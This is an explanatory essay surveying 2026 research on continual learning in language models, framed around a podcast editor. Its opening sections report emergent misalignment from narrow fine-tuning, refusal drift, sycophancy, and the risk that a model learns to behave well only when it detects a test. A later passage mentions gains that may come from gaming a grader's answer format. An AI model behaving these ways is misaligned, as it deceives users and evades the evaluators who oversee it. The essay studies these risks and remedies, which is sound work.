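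Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. It can also affect behavior outside the training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code could start behaving badly on questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), so the training text alone doesn't explain it. The model seems to have learned something about the intentions behind the code as well as how to write it.

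The podcast editor's transcripts are unlikely to contain anything so suspicious. But if the editor routinely rewrote quotations to make guests sound angrier, a model trained on those edits might learn that misleading people is acceptable and do so in other work too. This is an extrapolation from experiments on quite different material, but it gives the editor another reason to keep dishonest edits out of the training set.

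*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to patterns of internal activity that the model already had before fine-tuning. Harmful lessons in four unrelated subjects all drew on the same small set of patterns, which appear to represent a kind of character. When the researchers suppressed those patterns throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Editing the weights afterwards didn't remove the bad disposition, so the remedy has to work during training. It also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial fine-tuning service don't usually have.

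Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further evidence that misalignment depends partly on the original model. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to look for a version that learned the narrow lesson equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Careful training settings do a lot to prevent forgetting, but they may be less useful against misalignment.

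Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training affects behavior so widely, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains why the measurements are hard to compare. The misalignment rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and a model that has become less capable may also look misaligned. The paper's test therefore compares each fine-tuned model with the original and with a control trained on harmless material, and reports capability and refusals separately. Broad misalignment appears in many kinds of model, even with a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, so a small adapter isn't necessarily safe.

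### Safety tests that go out of date

All these changes can happen after a developer has finished testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the danger with a hypothetical programming assistant that learns from its users. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from what satisfies them, it may gradually refuse less often, even without an attack, because learning keeps changing the same weights that produce its refusals.

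The developer can test the model again after each update, but would at least have to keep the test conversations out of the training data. If the model also learns from those conversations, it may learn to behave well only when it detects a test.

The Oxford group also suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version before it must be retested. The results on forgetting suggest measuring that drift by changes in the model's answers, which predicted lost abilities much better than changes in its weights did. A limit on weight changes could therefore miss serious damage. Even a limit on changes in answers might miss emergent misalignment, which can show up on questions very different from those measured.

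Another proposal is to separate the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. Adding an adapter to fixed weights resembles this, but the adapter affects every answer, and even a rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment. Keeping the original weights fixed gives the developer a safe version to return to, but the combined model still needs its own tests.

Going back to an earlier version only helps if somebody notices the problem. OpenAI recognised its mistake within days because it was monitoring feedback from many users. The only user of a personal model might enjoy the flattery and never report it. The Oxford group therefore recommends detailed logs of what a model has learned, and continuous monitoring in place of one-off approval. It also hopes researchers will learn to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, but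 current methods for studying those mechanisms assume the model doesn't change. The group says none of its proposals is fully developed.

Saved notes don't change a model's weights, but they can change its behavior, so testing it with an empty memory can be misleading. With the same weights, GPT-5.2 adopted 5.7% of users' moral mistakes in one condition and 41.2% in another. Evaluators who want to know how an assistant treats long-standing users need to test it with realistic notes.

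Developers also set limits on how far a model should go to please its users. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI still released the April 2025 update because no test before release checked whether the model followed that rule. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when users like the new model.

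Those checks cover the model that OpenAI releases to everyone. An editor's own notes, or an adapter trained at home, come later, and often only the editor can test their effects. The editor could include a few deliberate mistakes, such as telling the model that a guest said "fifty" when the recording clearly has "fifteen", and see whether it objects.

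## Do today's models get better at a job with experience?

Most tests can't show whether an editor's six months of corrections have improved a model's transcripts, because the model starts every task with no record of earlier ones. In 2026, several research groups instead gave models series of related jobs and let them keep information from one job to the next. The weights stayed fixed in all of these tests, so anything a model learned had to be in its context window or in saved text.

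### The same system with and without its past

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests models on six jobs, each with a hidden pattern that a model can discover only by doing the work. In one, the model answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon reviews. The labels are deliberately obscure, and the database's quirks include listing prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The model can try up to 15 queries per question, and its score is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong. The other jobs are forecasting furniture sales, playing poker against opponents with exploitable habits, mapping radio transmitters, working on a codebase and interpreting health studies.

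Each system did every job twice, once keeping its history and once starting afresh for each item. Since some systems start from a higher level than others, the researchers measured improvement as a share of what was possible:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

On sales forecasts, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.42 out of 1 without its history and 0.80 with it. It gained 0.38 of a possible 0.58, or 65%.

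Few results were that good. Sonnet 4.6, with its whole history in context, had the highest average gain across the six jobs, at 25.4%. It learned a lot about sales and radio transmitters, but little about poker, the codebase or the health studies. No system learned much about the health studies, although experts had judged the pattern in them learnable. The models seem to have mistaken coincidences in the data for it.

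A model can improve more than another and still score lower. Sonnet 4.6 gained 18.2% when it kept its own notepad instead of its full history, while GPT-5.4 gained 7.8% with a notepad. GPT-5.4's overall score was slightly higher because Sonnet had started from a lower level.

Some models overreacted to the latest feedback. One treated its earlier sales forecast for a king-size bed frame in New York as too high, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. When its next results suggested that this was too low, it switched to predicting growth of 16% a year, reaching 580. It had years of sales data to consult but gave more weight to the most recent score. Similarly, after the podcast editor calls one opening too long, the model might make the next one only two sentences.

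### Keeping the history or writing lessons from it

The same experiment compared ways of storing experience. These are the average gains for the two models that the researchers tested with several methods:

| What the system kept | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Facts that Mem0 extracted and searched | 20.2% | – |
| History that a coding tool condensed when it grew long (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6% | 23.9% |
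| ACE's playbook | 8.6% | – |
| A notepad that the model rewrote | 7.8% | 18.2% |

The full history did at least as well as most of the systems built to improve on it. Mem0 tied with it on gain, although GPT-5.4 scored higher overall with the full history. The margin of error on GPT-5.4's 20.1% is about nine points either way, so the differences between the full history and Mem0 or Codex could be due to chance. ACE cost more than three times as much to run as the full history and gained less than half as much, though it had the highest score on the codebase.

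Notes could help or hurt, depending on the job. At poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 points when it started every hand afresh, 340 with its full history and only 115 with its notepad. On sales forecasts, the notepad produced the best result of any system.

*Learn2Play Bench*, by Li and colleagues, gives a second comparison, using text games and newer models. Scores are out of 100, and the rise is how much an agent's score increased from its first two or three games to its last two or three. EvoTest, the only method here not described earlier, rewrites the agent's instructions after each game.

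| What the agent kept | Kimi K3: average score | Kimi K3: rise | Claude Opus 5: average score | Claude Opus 5: rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Complete records | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Reflexion's lessons | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| ReasoningBank's lessons | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| Agent Workflow Memory's procedures | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |
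| EvoTest's instructions | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |

Complete records worked best for Kimi K3, but several methods worked about equally well for Opus 5. Agent Workflow Memory helped least, perhaps because it saves nothing from failures and most of these games begin with failures.

EvoTest's results with Kimi K3 show why looking only at improvement from early to late games can mislead. The agent hardly improved, yet it averaged 16 points more than the agent that kept nothing from earlier games. It must have either learned most of what it needed in the first few games or benefited from EvoTest's software from the start.

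### One failure, one rule

In the gem-making game, players combine raw materials into gems, then combine those gems into more valuable ones. Most wrong combinations produce nearly worthless slag. One Opus 5 agent using EvoTest tried jade with opal and got slag. EvoTest then rewrote the agent's instructions to forbid combining any of the more advanced gems, including a pair that would have worked. The agent obeyed this rule, so it never saw any evidence that the rule was wrong. It scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 in its five games, when 791 was possible.

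If an editor rejects an opening because its joke falls flat, the result could be a note that reads "never open with a joke". The model would then stop offering jokes, and the editor could never approve a good one. The note should record which joke failed and why, and the editor should occasionally ask for an opening that breaks the rule.

This one run doesn't show that written rules are always worse than records. In the same game, Kimi K3 with EvoTest averaged 82% of the maximum across its best scores from three runs, while Opus 5 with complete records reached 17%. Another Opus 5 agent, in a different harness and without EvoTest, made a similar mistake. After one failure, it decided never to combine the top gems and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points.

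### When written procedures pay off

In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better when they write their own skill files. They arranged 100 tasks from easy to hard in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise its skills. GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 each went through the tasks twice, once keeping their experience from earlier tasks and once starting afresh on every task.

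Experience raised the average score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field. The average improvement was 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, a relative gain of about 16%. The largest improvement was in healthcare, where GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 32% to 86% on questions with one exact answer. Some of that gain may come from learning which answer format the grading program accepts.

To find out whether the skill files were responsible, the researchers ran two of the models in three fields with the history and feedback but no skill files. On tasks with valid answers, the average score was 0.469 with no experience, 0.585 with history and feedback, and 0.582 when the models also wrote skill files, so writing the files did not raise the average.

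The average combines two kinds of task that had different results. On questions with one exact answer, skills helped in five of the six combinations and made no difference in the sixth. On open-ended questions, the history alone did better in five of six, possibly because the skills tied the model too closely to earlier solutions. For the podcast, this suggests writing a skill file for the transcript's format and giving the model complete past examples when it has to choose a highlight.

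GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. Many of its skills were specific to one task, so they made the collection harder to search and didn't help with later work. So the number of notes in a memory file is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

### Does the lesson fit the next case?

In half of the text games, the situation changes each time but the rules don't. To see whether this slows learning, Li and colleagues also ran those ten games with the situation held constant.

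| Model | Improvement per game, same situation | Improvement per game, changing situations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 points | 2.23 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 points | 2.34 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 points | 3.51 points |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 points | 3.57 points |

Of these four models, Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the situation repeated and slowest when it changed. So an editor who retested it on last month's transcripts would overestimate how much it had learned.

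A model may fail to improve with experience because it follows an irrelevant pattern in past examples. In one game, the player has to work out a king's tastes from the banquet dishes he accepts or rejects, and the menu changes each time. In the game's logs, GPT-5 Mini often served the first dish on the menu, although the king had rejected some dishes in that position. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes, worked out that sourness didn't matter to him, and went on to test temperature and salt. Similarly, a model choosing podcast passages might learn that the editor likes ones from the middle of an interview, when the editor actually likes moments when a guest admits a mistake.

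Asawa and colleagues found a similar weakness when they looked at the first item after each change in conditions, before the model had any feedback on them. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, barely improved on those items. Nearly all their improvement came from repeated practice under the same conditions.

### The software around the model

The harness can affect learning as much as the choice of model. In the text games, Opus 5 averaged 53.8 in OpenCode, an open-source programming tool, and 62.3 in Claude Code. Its scores also rose more over a series of games in Claude Code, by 27.1 points compared with 21.3 in OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 41.1 in OpenCode and 54.8 in Codex, OpenAI's own tool. Li and colleagues think one reason for these differences is that companies train their models on their own harnesses.

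Kimi K3 and Opus 5 did better in OpenCode than with the dedicated memory methods, but GPT-5 Mini did not. OpenCode lets the model decide when to look back through earlier games, do a calculation or check a plan, whereas the memory methods follow a fixed routine. The model has to be good enough to use that freedom. GPT-5 Mini averaged 22.3 in OpenCode, compared with 30.5 under a fixed routine with no memory of earlier games.

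### How people did at the same games

The researchers also had 21 to 30 college students play each game. The students couldn't use AI or write code, and the highest scorers earned a bonus. Each player's peak is their best score in five or ten games.

| Player | Peak score | Average score | Rise from early to late games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
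| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |

The best students had higher peak scores than every agent. But the researchers picked those students separately for each game, based on their peak scores, while each agent's figure is the average peak from three runs, without selecting the best. The highest of 25 scores will tend to be high even when nobody is especially good. If 25 equally skilled players had peaks that varied by chance around 43.6, with a standard deviation of 20, the highest would typically be about 83.

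The agents in the table averaged higher scores than the best students and improved at least as much. They were far ahead of the typical student on every measure. So today's best agents learn more than most people do from a few attempts at games with hidden rules and instant, consistent scoring. These results don't show how agents and people would compare at learning from an editor's feedback, which is slower and less consistent.

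Li and colleagues suggest that people reach higher peak scores because they explore more. The researchers compared the three best students in each fixed game with Opus 5 agents using six memory settings. The students changed their moves more from one game to the next (a similarity of 0.54, against 0.66 for the agents, where 1 means identical). After a score fell, students set a new personal best in the next game 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. The evidence that students recover faster is weak because it rests on only 39 student setbacks, and the researchers had picked these students for their high personal bests.

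Agents were better than students at careful, repetitive work. In one game, the player experiments on a machine and then predicts its output. The two highest-scoring students ran 40 and 17 tests in their first round and none in their last. An Opus 5 agent wrote programs to search for the machine's rules, checked whether any other rules would fit, and got perfect scores in its fourth and fifth games.

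### Fixing an assignment or doing the next one better

The *Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work than games are, with 120 tasks created by more than 50 professionals. Each task has five assignments for the same imaginary employer, and the agent must pass one to unlock the next. In one task, a chip company uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists the fixes in newer versions, investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security and writes a notice for customers about the remaining bugs. The later assignments use findings from the earlier ones.

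Every agent took the exam twice. The first time, it could submit each assignment once. The second time, if a submission failed, the agent got a hint about the type of requirement it had missed and one chance to revise.

| System | Assignments passed, one submission | Assignments passed, hint and revision | Tasks finished, one submission | Tasks finished, hint and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 42.2% | 47.7% | 24 of 120 | 28 of 120 |
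| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 27.0% | 40.2% | 8 of 120 | 23 of 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% | 14 of 120 | 21 of 120 |
| Qwen3.8-Max in Hermes-Agent | 25.7% | 26.7% | 3 of 120 | 3 of 120 |

Opus 5 had the best result of the 17 systems. The hint and revision raised scores for 16 of them, by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

That improvement doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned from experience. If the editor says "check the names" and the model changes "Catherine" to "Katharyn", the transcript is better, but the editor doesn't yet know whether the model will get the name right next month. In the exam, a successful revision also unlocks the next assignment, which the agent might have passed anyway. If an agent fails the first assignment but could do the other four without help, one successful revision would raise its score on that task from zero to five, even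 if it learned nothing useful for the rest.

Agents could keep notes throughout both runs, and neither run tested agents without them. The exam's creators say that isolating the notes' effect would require a comparison in which the software erases them before each task. Until someone runs that comparison, the exam shows how much work agents can finish but gives only limited evidence of how much they learn along the way.

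The totals are low partly because the agent has to meet every requirement of an assignment, and there are about 27 on average. An agent that met each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 58% of assignments. The grader, itself a language model, agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements. If its mistakes were spread evenly, it would misjudge at least one requirement in more than half of all submissions, and a single mistake can fail a submission that met them all.

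The fall in pass rates over the five assignments doesn't mean that agents lose track of earlier work. With a revision allowed, Opus 5 passed 103 first assignments but only 28 fifth ones, because it never reached most of the later ones. It passed 66% of the second assignments it attempted, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth and 70% of the 40 fifth ones. These rates don't show improvement either, because the agent reached later assignments only in tasks it was already doing well.

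### A head start that fades

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without access to their earlier work. The agents built programs that make predictions from data, such as forecasts of traffic or electricity use. The tasks came in series of three to five, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files throughout a series, while the other started every task without them. A hidden test scored every solution afterwards.

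The researchers wanted to reward agents for finding good solutions early, so they averaged each agent's best score so far over the 30 minutes. Suppose two agents both finish with a score of 80, but one reaches it after five minutes and the other after ten. The first averages 67 and the second 53.

| Model | Effect of experience on the average over time | Effect on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
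| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

After a quarter of the allotted time, agents with experience led those without it by an average of 24 points. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only Sonnet 4.6 had clearly better final results with experience. Most agents ran each series only once. Across three repeats with GPT-5.6 Sol, the effect of experience on the average over time varied by as much as seven points, so the smaller gains on that measure could be noise.

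Experience mainly gave the agents a better start. Kimi K3 produced its first working solution about nine minutes sooner. But once the researchers adjusted for the time and quality of the first solution, no agent kept an advantage, so experience hadn't made the agents better at improving their work. Similarly, a model with good notes might save an editor time by producing an acceptable first draft sooner, even if the final transcript is no better after the usual revisions.

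Another test replaced the full history with summary cards that the agents had written about earlier tasks. Some agents got cards from related tasks, some from unrelated tasks, and some got none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, related and unrelated cards improved the final score by about the same amount, so the improvement didn't come from specific knowledge of the earlier tasks. An editor who gets better drafts after adding a page of notes could check for this by trying a page written for an unrelated show.

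Stronger models may have less to gain from experience. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the best final scores without experience, and their scores fell slightly with it. But ability doesn't fully explain which models benefit. In the text games, Opus 5.5 had the highest average in OpenCode, while Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most.

### Training a model to draw better lessons

If models write poor lessons, training may help them write better ones. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) used two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One copy, the actor, tried three or five tasks, such as cooling a potato and putting it on a table in a simulated house. The other, the reflector, read the record and rewrote the actor's instructions. The actor then tried new tasks of the same type once each.

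The researchers trained only the reflector. During training, it wrote several versions of the instructions, and the actor repeated the same tasks with each. Training then favoured the kind of instructions that had worked best. For the final test, the researchers used types of task that the reflector had not seen in training. These are the actor's success rates when the reflector read three attempts at a time:

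| Type of task | Original instructions | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and put it somewhere | 13.3% | 42.4% | 49.2% |
| Find two objects and put them somewhere | 27.7% | 34.6% | 42.5% |
| Find an object and read it | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.4% |
| Find a wand and use it | 10.4% | 18.8% | 14.1% |

Training helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, counting those with five attempts, so drawing useful lessons is partly a skill that a model can learn. On the cooling task, however, most of the improvement came from having a reflector at all. The reported scores also overstate how well both reflectors did, because each wrote ten sets of instructions per run and the researchers reported the best set's score on the same tasks they had used to choose it.

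The skill didn't always carry over to a different environment. A reflector trained with five attempts at a time on a grid-based game beat the untrained one on four of six household tasks, but one trained with three at a time did worse on all six. Shalev and colleagues suspect that small batches contained too few successes to learn from.

### Is the model learning, or the user?

In the cooling task, the actor's weights stayed the same and it saved no notes, but its success rate more than tripled because something else got better at instructing it. A person can also learn to give a model better instructions. After six months, the podcast editor probably explains highlights more precisely, mentions difficult names in advance and knows which jobs to leave to the model, so the drafts would improve even if the model's memory were empty.

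In these six studies, the system's feedback came from databases, games, grading programs and other models rather than a person. None of these sources got better at explaining, so the gains found by comparing the system with and without experience came from the system alone. In ordinary use, the gains combine the user's progress with the system's, as they may have in the week-long trial of the desktop assistant Coco.

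An editor can separate them by saving an early request and testing both it and a current one on held-out transcripts, with and without the saved notes. Suppose 20 transcripts gave these results:

| | Empty memory | Six months of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Request from the first month | 10 good openings | 12 good openings |
| Current request | 15 good openings | 16 good openings |

The new request and the notes together add six openings. The new request adds five when the memory is empty and four when the notes are already there. The notes add two to the old request but only one to the new one, perhaps because the editor now includes in the request what the notes used to supply. A difference of one or two openings could be chance, so this editor would have good reason to keep the new request but little evidence that the notes help.

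## Are saved notes enough, or must the weights change?

If six months of notes improve only one or two of 20 openings, the notes may be badly written, or notes may be the wrong way to teach an editor's skill. Patel (2025) argues for the second explanation with a saxophone example. A child learns to play by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns to play this way, however often the teacher improves the instructions.

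In August 2026, Patel retold the story in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, this time with students who write the notes themselves, as AI agents now do. He concluded that even in an endless line of students, none would ever play well on the first try.

The argument is that skilled work depends on abilities people gain through practice and largely can't put into words. Notes contain only words, so on this argument they can't make a model skilled. The argument also assumes that the model lacks these abilities to begin with, which is true of a child with her first saxophone but less obviously true of a model trained on much of the public internet.

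### How much has to be learned on the job

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner with a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the dinner said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that it isn't worth building a separate training pipeline for each task when a job involves a hundred such judgements a day. People learn to make them from experience and a little feedback.

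This differs from the saxophone argument, because it accepts that training could teach the skill and objects to the cost of setting it up.

Dario Amodei gave two replies in his February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. First, he said, developers train a model on a wide range of office tasks in the hope that it will handle new ones, not to cover every skill it will need. GPT-2 similarly generalised better than GPT-1 after training on more varied text. Second, he said, programmers seldom complain that Claude Code hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it learns from reading the code what might take a new employee six months to learn.

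Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written memory of the work. Amodei replied that in that case the model had learned everything it needed from its context window. They seem to agree about programming, and much of their disagreement is therefore about how much of other jobs exists in a form a model can read.

A podcast leaves a fairly good record of past work. Amodei expects an AI video editor to watch earlier interviews, study past edits, read what the audience says online, and ask the staff questions. Past edits show what the human editor cut but often not why. The model could ask, but an editor who chose a passage by ear may not know the reason.

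### Examples instead of descriptions

Saved notes can contain examples of a skill instead of a description of it. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its first few suggestions are bad, so he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it the result. The model can then make good suggestions for the next paragraph, although he hasn't explained his style. He complains that this understanding disappears when the session ends, but he could save the rewritten paragraphs and paste them into the next session.

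The saxophone example obscures this option because an edited paragraph, unlike a written description of a solo, is a complete sample of what the learner has to produce. Patel's criticism of summaries is stronger. He reports that Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked hard on, because the summary of the session left out the reason for it. The full record would have contained the reason, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that complete records work better than rewritten lessons.

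Complete records take up a lot of space. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that two screenshots a second of computer work, at 250 tokens each, would fill a million-token context window in about half an hour. If text and audio are enough, a working day takes roughly 100,000 tokens, including 30,000 for reading and 60,000 for six hours of thinking at the speed of speech. A year then takes about 35 million.

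The podcast needs much less. If a raw transcript and its edited version take up 25,000 tokens together, a million tokens can hold 40 pairs, or about nine months of weekly episodes. But the model may not use all 40 well. Epoch AI notes that models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes go badly wrong well before their context windows are full. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) predicts that longer contexts alone will reach a limit on long tasks, and warns that searching saved records also gets less reliable as outdated ones accumulate.

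Epoch AI suggests storing experience as the keys and values that attention uses, instead of as words, and training those directly. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested a related method called Cartridges, which keeps the model fixed and trains a small component to stand in for a long context. Over three unrelated tasks, scores stayed mostly flat or fell. Storing experience in a form other than words wasn't enough to produce a better learner in this test, but the test used only one small model, so it doesn't rule the idea out.

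### Reminding a model and teaching it something new

A professional saxophonist who joins a new band can learn a lot from a page of notes, such as which songs to play, how fast, and who takes the first solo. The notes direct an ability to play that they couldn't have created. A language model may often be in the same position. Many models succeed at a task on some tries and fail on others, so they evidently have most of the ability, and a note may be enough to make them use it.

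Notes are less promising when the model lacks the ability, and by one argument no amount of context can make up for this. Language models get much of their ability by imitating text. In the argument's example, one network begins by playing a video game at random and becomes an expert after a million updates to its weights. A second network learns to copy the first one's moves at every stage, and then its own weights are fixed. The second network may play like a beginner or an expert, and may even imitate a short stretch of improvement. But to keep improving as the first did, it would have to reproduce a million changes to the first network's weights using a calculation that never changes. By the same reasoning, a model that imitates skilled people gets much of their knowledge but not their way of gaining more.

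This argument is strongest for long periods of learning about something completely new, like a scientist's 20-year career. It is weaker for six months of podcast editing, most of which resembles work the model has seen. Models are also trained by reinforcement learning, so imitation isn't their only source of ability. In the text games, models with fixed weights worked out unfamiliar rules over five or ten games. There may well be a limit to what they can learn this way, but these experiments don't show where it is.

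Some evidence suggests that changeable weights would push the limit back. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that Google researchers gave the model that had studied Manchu and then Kalamang extra blocks of weights that update at different speeds. With three levels of these blocks, the model did nearly as well as when it had learned one language alone. But Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that this line of work probably just makes the model forget a little less, and that people still have to supply the model with neatly packaged data.

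### Would training do better?

Even if notes are limited, training on the same experience might not work any better. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, however, replied that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems. He thinks a model could probably run the training itself and that only a convenient product is missing. He also thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he considers these differences of degree and expects them to shrink.

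The experiments support Greenblatt's account of the obstacles. Kongsilp's shopping models collapsed when they judged themselves, while Fallah and colleagues' model more than doubled its success rate on new scenarios when a program checked its work. So Greenblatt's recipe is plausible for names and speaker labels, but much less certain for highlights, which have no correct answers to check against.

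Goedecke is more pessimistic. In 2023, many programmers expected to fine-tune models on their companies' code and get an assistant that understood it. According to Goedecke, these efforts mostly failed, and an automatic process is unlikely to succeed where deliberate fine-tuning did not. He has little direct evidence, since companies rarely write up their failures. He relies mainly on the absence of such a service from AI coding companies, which would have good reason to sell one if it worked.

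In a simpler experiment, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026, *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*) taught small Qwen models 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Each lesson changed the weights left by the one before. Some test questions required applying a fact, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid with liquid nitrogen in it.

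After lessons that each repeated a single statement, the model answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly, compared with 46% after lessons that each used 24 varied examples. The original model got 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt, although the marking was more lenient.

A further test changed the early and late lessons separately. Using varied examples for ten later facts raised accuracy on an earlier one by about 38 percentage points, while how the researchers taught the earlier fact made no clear difference. So an editor could carefully teach a model Katharyn's name, and the model could still forget it after lessons about other guests that lacked varied examples. Those lessons wouldn't affect a line in a notes file, as long as nobody rewrites the file.

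Facts are easiest to put in a note, so skills would be a fairer test of training. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods, including two that rewrite the model's instructions and several that change its weights. One series of tasks covered software tools, financial questions and biology. With GEPA, which rewrites instructions, the model improved quickly on finance but lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology. Self-distillation was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three.

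The order reversed when the model had to learn that some facts on Wikipedia had changed. GEPA worked best for teaching the new facts, though it made the model's answers about unchanged facts somewhat worse. Self-distillation harmed those answers far more, roughly halving the score. On series of tasks in Gmail, a written playbook and fine-tuning both helped, but the researchers tried them on different models.

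GEPA's forgetting occurred partly because the test made it carry one set of instructions from task to task. An editor can keep finance and biology instructions in separate files, and the older file will still work as well as before. The results also come mainly from one model with 8 billion weights, run with reasoning switched off.

Training a lesson into the weights can't add anything the lesson left out. *Cortex* (2026), which presents a way to train the contents of a context window into the weights, acknowledges that experience text can't convey may have to be learned some other way. If the editor's notes don't capture what makes a story good, a model trained to reproduce their effect won't learn it from them. The saxophone student lacked practice as much as memory. A model that tried many openings and got reliable feedback on each could improve by saving the attempts or by training on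 them. Without feedback, neither would help much.

### Waiting for the next model

Users might not need to teach a model if the next one is good enough without being taught. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He expects ever larger systems to eventually seem to learn like people. More recently, Transformer quoted him saying he would rather companies didn't offer continual learning to the public, because it would give them a fast, personalised feedback loop to exploit.

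Patel's own ratings partly support Lambert. In June 2025 he gave models five out of ten for his podcast tasks. By February 2026 he thought they might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips, though he still had no lasting way to teach them. These are casual ratings of slightly different tasks, and he was still hiring people to do the work.

The founders of Engram, a start-up that trains models on a team's knowledge, take the opposite view. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, they say that models are held back less by a lack of intelligence than by a poor understanding of new and changing situations. They have a product to sell, but the distinction is useful. A new release may be better at telling speakers apart or recognising a good story, so the editor can teach it less about those, but somebody will still have to tell it that this show keeps its sentences short.

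Whether to switch depends on how much of the teaching carries over. Let t be the improvement that teaching brought to the old model, and r the new model's lead when neither has any lessons. If a share s of the improvement carries over, the new model is better when

r + st > t, or r > (1 − s)t

Suppose the old model chose 10 good openings out of 20 before teaching and 14 after, so t = 4. The new model chooses 12 without lessons, so r = 2. If the lessons exist only in the old model's weights, s is 0 and the editor should keep the old model. If half the improvement carries over, the two models are level at 14, and if more than half does, the new model is better. A later release that chooses 15 without lessons would beat the taught model even if nothing carried over.

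*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this favours notes, which each new release can inherit. In its example, a model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each. Half a million tokens of space would last 50 days, by which time a better model might be available to condense the notes. The essay says today's notes are poor because it is hard to guess what a fresh copy of the model won't know. It suggests training models to write notes by scoring how well a fresh copy does with them, on both similar and unrelated tasks. Shalev and colleagues' trained reflector is an early version of this, and it helped with most of the household tasks.

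Notes don't always transfer well to a new model, however. Some make up for a weakness the new model doesn't have, and GPT-5.5's puzzle scores with notes eventually fell below its scores without them. The editor should test the new model with an empty memory as well as with the old notes. The original before-and-after transcripts are the safest to keep, because they can go into any later model's prompt or training data.

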